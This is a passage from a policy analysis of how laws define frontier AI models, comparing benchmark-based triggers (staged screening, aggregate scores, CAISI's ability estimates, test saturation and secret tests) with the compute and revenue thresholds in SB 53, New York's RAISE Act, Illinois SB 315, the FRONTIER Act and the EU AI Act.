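To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models in stages. Developers would first run MMLU-Pro, and a model that scored below 65% would need no further tests. They would then run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 on the others, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%. Only the models that remained would go through the other tests and receive a combined score. The percentages are illustrative.

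The specialist mathematics model scored 40% on MMLU-Pro, so the first step would exclude it, and adding a second mathematics test would not change that. Small developers would benefit most from this part of the proposal, because they would usually need only one cheap test, which many of them run anyway, to learn that the heavier duties did not apply.

MMLU-Pro alone would exclude 19 of the 33 models. The wording of the second step is ambiguous. It would exclude three more models if failing either test is enough, but only one if a model has to fail both. On the first reading, 11 models would remain, and the combined score would then exclude Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro. The same nine models would be covered without any screening.

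The minimums are lenient for models with fairly even abilities. A model that only just met all three could not reach GPT-4o's combined score even with a perfect result on HumanEval. For uneven models, though, the screening works like a mild every-benchmark rule, since one poor result on MMLU-Pro exempts a model however well it would do on the other benchmarks. This exempts harmless specialized models, but it also gives developers of powerful models a reason to lower a score deliberately.

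### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether the ranking of the 33 models survives changes to the data. They measured this with Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models keep their order:

| Change | Correlation with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points added to results | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
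| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed before setting the weights | 0.81 on average |

Removing one benchmark reverses the order of between 18 and 23 of the 528 pairs among 33 models, and removing two reverses between 31 and 53. This is good evidence that the weights do not depend much on exactly which models are in the regulator's table.

It is weaker evidence about which models would be covered, because the tests measure the whole ranking, including many pairs of models far from the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o's 0.99, and would have been covered if it had answered five more of HumanEval's 164 questions correctly. Removing a benchmark also changed the number of covered models in the earlier recount, which used plain averages.

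The data have other limits. The trial used four of the six proposed benchmarks and left out both tests that involve software tools. DeepSeek-R1's results were broken, and a few other entries were estimates. The first component explained 69% of the variation, less than the nearly 80% that Ruan and colleagues found, and the second explained another 18%. The combined score therefore leaves out a good deal of what distinguishes these models.

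Most importantly for the worry about small models, Hobbhahn and colleagues removed benchmarks but never added a narrow one, and the table contains no model built for a single task. They describe the method as "clearly sufficiently robust" for practical purposes, but the evidence better fits their own caution that the analysis is preliminary and that a more rigorous one is necessary.

### How a US agency combines results

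The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, already produces combined estimates of this kind. These estimates create no legal duties, but they show that a public body can run a set of benchmarks on leading models and publish a single figure for each.

To evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) built an ability scale from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It used a simple form of item response theory, in which a model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's index. Unlike Epoch AI, CAISI works with individual tasks and does not give each benchmark its own slope. It then converts abilities into points, so that a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

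| Model | Estimated ability, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

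Results on individual tests can differ greatly from the overall estimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall estimate is 199 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6's, yet it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests in the evaluation, by 97% to 92%, 96% to 95% and 96% to 94%. On a test of abstract puzzles it was far behind, with 46% against 63%. Any one of the mathematics results would have brought it under an any-benchmark rule with Opus 4.6 as the reference.

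CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each area equally, so having three mathematics tests did not give mathematics three times the influence. The same approach would have prevented the reversal in the specialist example. If MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond form one area, mathematics another and programming a third, the specialist scores 0.633 and GPT-4o scores 0.655, and adding a second, similar mathematics test changes neither figure. But the specialist is much closer to GPT-4o than under the plain average, because mathematics counts for a third of the score instead of a quarter. The regulator would still have to justify how it divided the subjects.

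The agency also published margins of error, which a legal rule could use. The margins for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini overlap, so a threshold between their two estimates would be hard to defend.

### Developers who want a low score

A developer could try to escape the heavier duties by making its model worse at the tests, or by testing a capable model badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues answer that low scores would damage the developer's reputation. They would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower a score, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to enforce this. They would also specify how to run each test. For instance, the model would reason before answering, see no worked examples, and take MMLU-Pro once and the other three question sets three times each. If the regulator got substantially better results with the methods the developer claimed to have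 used, the regulator's results would count.

The argument from reputation is only partly convincing. A developer could report a poor result under the official procedure and advertise a better one from a different procedure, and both could be accurate. For example, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which examined another Chinese model, CAISI used a prompt from the developer that specified how to lay out the answer, and scores on the mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower without it. A company that wanted a low score could choose not to mention a helpful prompt.

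Screening makes this problem worse. Without it, OpenAI's o3-mini would have stayed above GPT-4o's combined score even with a zero on MMLU-Pro, because its other results were high enough. With screening, a drop from 79% to just under 65% on that one test would have been enough for it to avoid all the later steps.

An honest mistake could have the same effect. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro in a broken test run, so the proposed steps would have exempted it after its first test. A regulator could reduce this risk by checking any result that looks too low for the model's training compute or its published scores on other tests.

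The European Commission has since gained better tools for checking results itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), when it decides to evaluate a model, it can require access to the model's weights, its source code or anything else available to the provider's employees. It can also make the provider turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. These powers would help the Commission detect a deliberately poor test and make it harder for the provider to collect secret questions.

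### Public questions and secret ones

All six benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could add hidden questions, or run hidden benchmarks through an online service. This conflicts with the proposal's other aim of letting developers work out for themselves whether they are covered, which they can do only with public questions.

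CAISI's evaluation gives some idea of how much the choice of tests can matter. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with models released two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, which the agency had committed to in advance and which included secret tests, it was about eight months behind the leading American models. A law covering models no more than six months behind the frontier would therefore cover V4 Pro if it relied on DeepSeek's benchmarks, but not if it relied on CAISI's.

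Leaked questions are only one possible reason for the difference. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or the model may be better at some things than others. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's secret software test, they scored 44% and 60%. Leaked public questions could explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, but a harder test can also widen the gap between two models.

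A sensible compromise would be to let developers use public tests to estimate where their models fall relative to the threshold, and have the regulator use secret tests in close cases. Most small developers would never face the secret tests. Those near the threshold would be less certain of their status, because they could not run the deciding tests themselves.

### When to retire a test

The proposed definition of saturation is too strict to work well. CAISI's July 2026 results for five models include a 30-question mathematics test on which the best three scored 100%, 99.5% and 98.6%. Even if these were the three most capable models, the test would not count as saturated, because the third scored 1.4 points below the maximum.

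GPQA-diamond is a more important example because it has the largest weight in the formula. The same five models scored between 90.4% and 95.5% on it, with margins of about two points each. It hardly separates models that differ widely on other tests, such as PortBench, where they ranged from 42% to 80%. Hobbhahn and colleagues would allow the regulator to assume a lower maximum score when some questions have wrong answers or none, which might be enough to retire GPQA-diamond. A better rule would retire a test when it can no longer distinguish the leading models from those a year behind.

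They expected that some of their tests would soon stop distinguishing between leading models. They thought it plausible that HumanEval had already stopped doing so by May 2025, and that MMLU-Pro was close. By July 2026, CAISI no longer ran MMLU-Pro on new models and listed it as a "historical" benchmark.

Removing such tests too late could distort the formula's results, because it divides each result by the spread of scores on the test. If the regulator's table came to contain mostly recent models with nearly equal scores on one test, a one-point difference on that test would count for more and more, even if it was only chance. Keeping old and weak models in the table would prevent this, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend including a wide range of models.

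One proposal for expensive benchmarks is to run only part of them, such as 50 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. By Wang's rule of thumb, if two models each solve about half of 50 problems, their scores would need to differ by about 14 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With all 500 problems, a difference of between four and five points would be enough. When a model is close to the threshold, the full test is probably worth paying for if the law can impose fines of millions of euros.

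### Who chooses the list

Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that signs of acceptance, such as citation counts, "can be arbitrary and prone to cherry-picking". They propose giving the final say to whoever selects the benchmarks, with advice from a group of experts in several fields. An earlier proposal, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), would have set up a permanent EU body to work on the quality of evaluations, including whether others can reproduce the results.

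Experts could probably agree that a Sudoku test does not belong in the suite, but they would find it harder to agree on how much programming should count compared with science. That weighting could decide whether a particular company is covered, and the simpler version of the formula lets the authority set the weights directly.

The choice of reference model is even more political. The proposal would place the threshold between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest model outside that group. This is circular, because the regulator must decide which models are the most advanced before it can calculate the score that defines them. The formula is useful only for applying that decision consistently to other models.

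Governments would have reasons to interfere with an official set of benchmarks. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. A list of benchmarks and weights would give governments more details they could press to change, and outsiders would find those changes harder to notice than a change to a single compute threshold.

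It would help if the agency published its reasons for choosing each benchmark and fixed the list before seeing how particular companies score. CAISI, for example, committed to a suite in advance. Committing in advance prevents an agency from choosing tests to get a result it wants, although the original choice can still favour some models.

### Changing the threshold or fixing it

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, threshold and testing instructions every six months. Without regular updates, the threshold would soon cover many models well behind the frontier. VibeThinker-3B, for example, scored 70% on GPQA-diamond, compared with GPT-4o's 44%, and is excellent at mathematics and programming. If it reached 65% on MMLU-Pro, a threshold based on GPT-4o would almost certainly cover it, even though it is far behind the best models of 2026.

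The threshold may change while a developer is training a model. This is less of a problem if the threshold only rises, as expected, because a developer who plans to stay below the current threshold will also be below the next one. Replacing the tests is riskier, since a model that does badly on the old suite may do well on the new one. The regulator could announce the next suite before it takes effect, or let developers choose between the old and new suites for a few months.

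CAISI's method is another way to make changes less abrupt. When CAISI stops running a benchmark on new models, it keeps the old results in its calculation, which keeps models from different periods on one scale. Six of the 15 benchmarks behind its July estimates were no longer run on new models. However, the July suite also no longer included the abstract puzzles that had counted for a fifth of the estimate in May. Such a change is harmless in research, but a company near a legal threshold could reasonably object to it.

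The alternative is to write a score into the law. In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, proposed a model bill that came close to this. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024), the bill would initially have classed a system trained with at least 10^24 operations as "medium concern" and required its developer to test it every month. If the system reached 80% on any one of certain benchmarks, it would have become "high concern" and needed a permit, so the developer would have had to stop training.

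This is an any-benchmark rule, and a fixed score of 80% goes out of date quickly. If GPQA-diamond had been on the list, GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model by 2026 standards, would have passed with 87%. But the bill also protected very small models by initially classing systems trained with less than 10^24 operations as low-concern and placing no restrictions on them, so no benchmark would have affected HRM or the geometry startup's model. Developers of specialised systems such as weather forecasting programs could also have used a short form to get a permit faster.

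The bill would have had an agency review the thresholds every year and correct any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz thought the agency should also relax thresholds that were no longer necessary. He found it odd that developers would have to register a system's final benchmark scores before training it. SB 1047 had the same difficulty with predictions.

One advantage of a fixed score is that everyone can read it in the law. *Legal Considerations* describes a middle course, in which the legislature puts a general definition in the statute and lets an agency issue and update a more specific one. The legislature would then decide that the law covers general-purpose models near the frontier, and the agency would decide which tests and scores show that a model qualifies.

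The AI Act already divides the work this way. But a delegated act can take six months to come into force, so a list that changed twice a year might already be due for replacement when it took effect. The Commission could perhaps put the method in a delegated act and the list in guidelines, which it can change faster. A company might then challenge a decision based on the list, on the grounds that Parliament and the Council never had a chance to reject it.

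### What the Commission has done with the proposal

There is no public sign that the Commission has adopted the formula, the screening steps or the list of six benchmarks. The experts' work fed into the consultation on its 2025 guidelines, but those guidelines contain no combined score. The internal note that LexisNexis summarised, which gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, dates from four months after the proposal.

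The Commission's later work has mostly concerned enforcement. The implementing regulation of July 2026 sets out how the Commission obtains access to models and appoints independent experts, but its chapter on evaluations names no benchmarks. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models. Such standards would mainly help companies show that they comply with their duties, so the lack of them does not rule out a separate list of benchmarks for deciding which companies have those duties.

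The EU is still paying for research that could lead to better tests. A funding call on CORDIS, its research database, invites projects to develop benchmarks for general-purpose models and ways to forecast new capabilities.

Staff numbers may limit what the Commission can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size should be able to run a few question sets on the leading models twice a year. Writing secret tests, investigating suspiciously low scores and defending every change to the list against well-funded companies would take much more work, and the same people also have to evaluate the risks of models that the law already covers.

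## What legislators chose in 2025 and 2026

American legislators left performance out of their definitions, so they don't have to maintain a list of benchmarks. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI, and all three cover models based on the compute used to train them. The most prominent federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, does the same.

### The three state laws

Senator Wiener wrote California's SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. Under the definitions summarised by the law firm Goodwin (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a program that only writes geometry proofs would not qualify even if its training exceeded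 the compute threshold.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train such a model, and a "large frontier developer" if it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, large developers must publish a transparency report for each model they release and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers that reach only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report.

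According to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum training compute cost of $100 million for frontier models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. The distillation rule would have covered some small, capable models without using a benchmark, because it depended on where a model's abilities came from. It would have missed models that were efficient for other reasons, and very cheap ones like VibeThinker-1.5B.

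In March 2026, New York removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 matches it too.

| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Money threshold | Performance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million annual revenue, for the heavier duties | None |
| New York, RAISE Act, first version | 10^26 | $100 million compute cost | None |
| New York, RAISE Act, since March 2026 | 10^26 | As in California | None |
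| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | None |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending, for the heavier duties | None |

No new benchmark can bring a small model under any of these texts, because outscoring the leading models doesn't change how many operations a model took to train. VibeThinker-3B took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a three-hundredth of the threshold, and the puzzle solver TRM took at most a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

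The agreement between the three states is weaker evidence than three independent decisions would be, because New York gave up its own wording for California's and Illinois used the same language. It shows that drafters found compute and revenue workable enough to put into law, but not that a benchmark-relative trigger would have failed. None of the three states has tried one, and the clause in SB 1047 was removed before anyone had to apply it.

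### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The draft of that proposal used California's compute threshold. It also put its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

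By July the sponsors had replaced the revenue line with a combination of revenue and AI spending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures both over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties of each tier, and each higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

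| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports, reports of serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

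The change affects different companies in opposite ways. An AI laboratory with a frontier model that earns $200 million a year and spends $2 billion a year on AI would be too small for California's heavier duties but would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill. A retailer with $10 billion in annual revenue that has trained one frontier model and spent $500 million on AI in three years would face California's heavier duties but would not be a large frontier developer under the federal bill. The federal test seems better at identifying serious AI developers, but a company could spend $20 billion on AI and remain in the lowest tier as long as it earned almost nothing.

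The bill uses benchmarks only to assess developers it already covers. An organisation that wants a licence to assess the very large developers must submit a plan that lists the benchmarks and other methods it will use and explains how they will keep pace with the technology. The government can revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete. A badly chosen benchmark could therefore lead to a poor assessment, but it could not bring a new company under the law.

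The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action as of September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee session in September to amend the bill and vote on it. But on 16 September the Energy and Commerce chair, Brett Guthrie, declined to set a date for a vote on what *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026) calls a bipartisan proposal to put guardrails on AI, and said the vote might not come until 2027. The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

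*Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reported in late November that this was still true of the frontier AI proposals. It also reported that Guthrie said in September that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance, a stronger statement than the one Mark quotes ("I'm not saying nothing will happen"). Obernolte and Trahan have since released a revised outline that would require companies with more than $5 billion in annual revenue to submit to outside evaluations. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so unless both chambers pass this one by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could then change the thresholds.

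### Who can change the thresholds

A summer 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final law leaves the decision to the legislature and requires the state's Department of Technology to advise it each year on any changes that the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers need. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

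Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a client briefing from another law firm, presents this yearly review as the answer to "scope creep", in which more models cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper and investment grows. Even if the review identifies the problem quickly, a change that the department recommends at the end of 2026 would normally not apply until January 2028. California's legislature usually finishes its work for the year by September, and most new laws take effect the following January.

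The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the numbers by regulation but not lower them.

| | Who changes the compute threshold | Direction | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Yearly recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary, by regulation | Up only | Review at least every two years |
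| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | When necessary |

This limit could prevent the Under Secretary from following the bill's own instructions. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking account of more efficient training methods and hardware. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would need to lower the threshold but would have no power to do so. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, as estimated from Ho and colleagues' data, it would fall by a factor of 36 in the two years between reviews. Even if it only halved each year, it would fall by a factor of four.

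The sponsors may have been more concerned about covering too many models. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. A power to raise the threshold would limit how many of these the law covers. It would also protect companies from an official who wanted to extend the law without asking Congress.

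A single threshold cannot correct both errors. Raising it would exclude more large models that have fallen behind the frontier, but it would also miss more small, efficient ones.

The federal bill would stop states from imposing new obligations of this kind on AI developers. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of such laws. If Congress passed the bill in this form, California probably could not lower its own threshold to make up for a federal one that was too high.

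### A benchmark trigger under California's criteria

SB 53 lists what the Department of Technology must consider when it recommends a definition. Developers should be able to determine as early as possible, preferably before they start training, whether the law covers them. The determination should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. The department must also consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards. It could later recommend a benchmark-relative trigger, but it would have to consider these same factors.

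A definition based on benchmark results would make it hard to determine early whether a model is covered. A developer can plan how much compute it will use, but it can only forecast its benchmark results. That is a problem when duties begin before training, as they would have under SB 1047. It is less of a problem under SB 53, because many of that law's duties concern what a company publishes when it releases a model. A developer could run the tests after training and still have time to write a transparency report. The law would have to count only the benchmarks and reference results that existed on the release date. Otherwise, a test published a year later could make the developer's earlier conduct unlawful.

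How simple a benchmark-based definition is to apply depends on its list of benchmarks. If the list is open and a result on any benchmark can qualify a model, a developer that wanted to be sure would have to check thousands of tests. With an official suite and the screening steps that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, most small developers would need only one cheap test, which is not much harder than adding up compute. However, the suite would need an update about every six months, and California's procedure for changing a definition takes at least a year. The legislature would therefore have to delegate the list to an agency, and it removed that kind of power from SB 53.

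A benchmark trigger is easier for outsiders to verify, at least for publicly available models. Testers may disagree about a score, and outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. Still, a regulator with access to both models could settle the question in days.

An aggregate rule with an official benchmark suite could therefore meet these criteria reasonably well, especially for duties that begin at release. A rule that referred only to "benchmarks commonly used", as SB 1047 did, would fail the first two criteria.

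### The arguments for a fixed number and a moving definition

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published three months before SB 53 became law, explains much of the preference for compute. Bommasani and colleagues considered training compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, mainly because a developer can estimate it in advance. They also thought it worked best combined with other measures, and that lawmakers should be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold.

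They were less favourable to using company size, since a small firm can build a very influential model. SB 53 uses revenue anyway, but partly meets their objection by requiring even a small firm that trains a frontier model to publish a transparency report. Revenue only determines whether the firm also has the more expensive duties. It is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, but has little to do with how dangerous the company's model is.

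In its August article, the Center for Data Innovation argues that definitions like California's have no strong technical basis. When the Biden administration chose the 10^26 threshold in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to, in February 2025. The Center recommends that Congress direct CAISI to develop a "dynamic definition" with advice from industry, and cites the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities as an existing example.

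The criticism of the number is fair, although it applies to most legal thresholds, including the $250 billion line for banks. The complaint that a compute threshold heavily burdens harmless models is less convincing for SB 53, because companies below the revenue line have only light duties. The European example is also weaker than the article implies, because although the EU's definition does change, the Commission still relies mainly on a compute threshold in practice.

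The proposed definition would rest on capabilities relevant to the risks that these laws address, such as weapons and cyberattacks, whereas SB 1047's clause was about general performance. A new geometry test would not affect which models were covered, and a small model could be covered only for an ability that might help somebody cause serious harm. But the article does not specify which tests would count, what score would matter or how often CAISI would update them. Companies advising on these questions would also have a stake in the answers.

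*Trust but Verify* (autumn 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists the choice of "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. Singer, who also worked on the California Report, helped design that approach. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies. On that view, the law can miss a few capable models and still be useful, because the largest developers will still report on the most advanced ones.

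The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise supports mandatory transparency as a starting point. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. He is defending transparency duties against stricter requirements, but his argument also applies to the scope of those duties, because a fixed compute threshold can become outdated as the technology changes.

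### What the compute threshold misses

The threshold has probably missed capable models already. Grok 3 passed 10^26 operations in February 2025. If the compute needed to reach the level of ability that 10^26 operations produced then fell sixfold each year, it would be about 4 × 10^24 operations by December 2026. If it only halved each year, it would be about 3 × 10^25. In either case, a company could match the first model above the threshold and have no duties under any of the three state laws. How much this matters depends on how dangerous early-2025 performance is, and no one has to report on that danger for models below the threshold.

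Distillation widens the gap. New York's first definition would have covered some distilled models. California's definition, as Orrick explains, counts the compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. It does not mention the compute used to train a separate model that the new one learned to imitate.

The total also excludes computation at the time of use. Reasoning models get better results by using more computation on each question, as VibeThinker-3B did on the AIME. Two companies could use the same amount of training compute and offer products with quite different abilities, and the law would treat them alike. A performance test would reveal the difference if it specified how much computation the model could use.

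A compute threshold can also cover a small company unexpectedly. If a startup downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning it, the total still exceeds the threshold, so on a literal reading the startup may have trained a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act's wording on compute is nearly the same and leaves the same doubt. SB 1047's final version was clearer because it set separate minimums for the compute and cost of the fine-tuning itself. Under SB 53, the startup would have only the lighter duties. Unlike a developer worried about benchmarks, it could also avoid the problem by starting from a smaller model.

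California's legislature knew that its definition might become too narrow. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that less advanced models, or models from smaller companies, could one day create catastrophic risks serious enough to require another law. But SB 53 requires no reports about models below the threshold, so legislators will need another source to learn when those models pose such risks.
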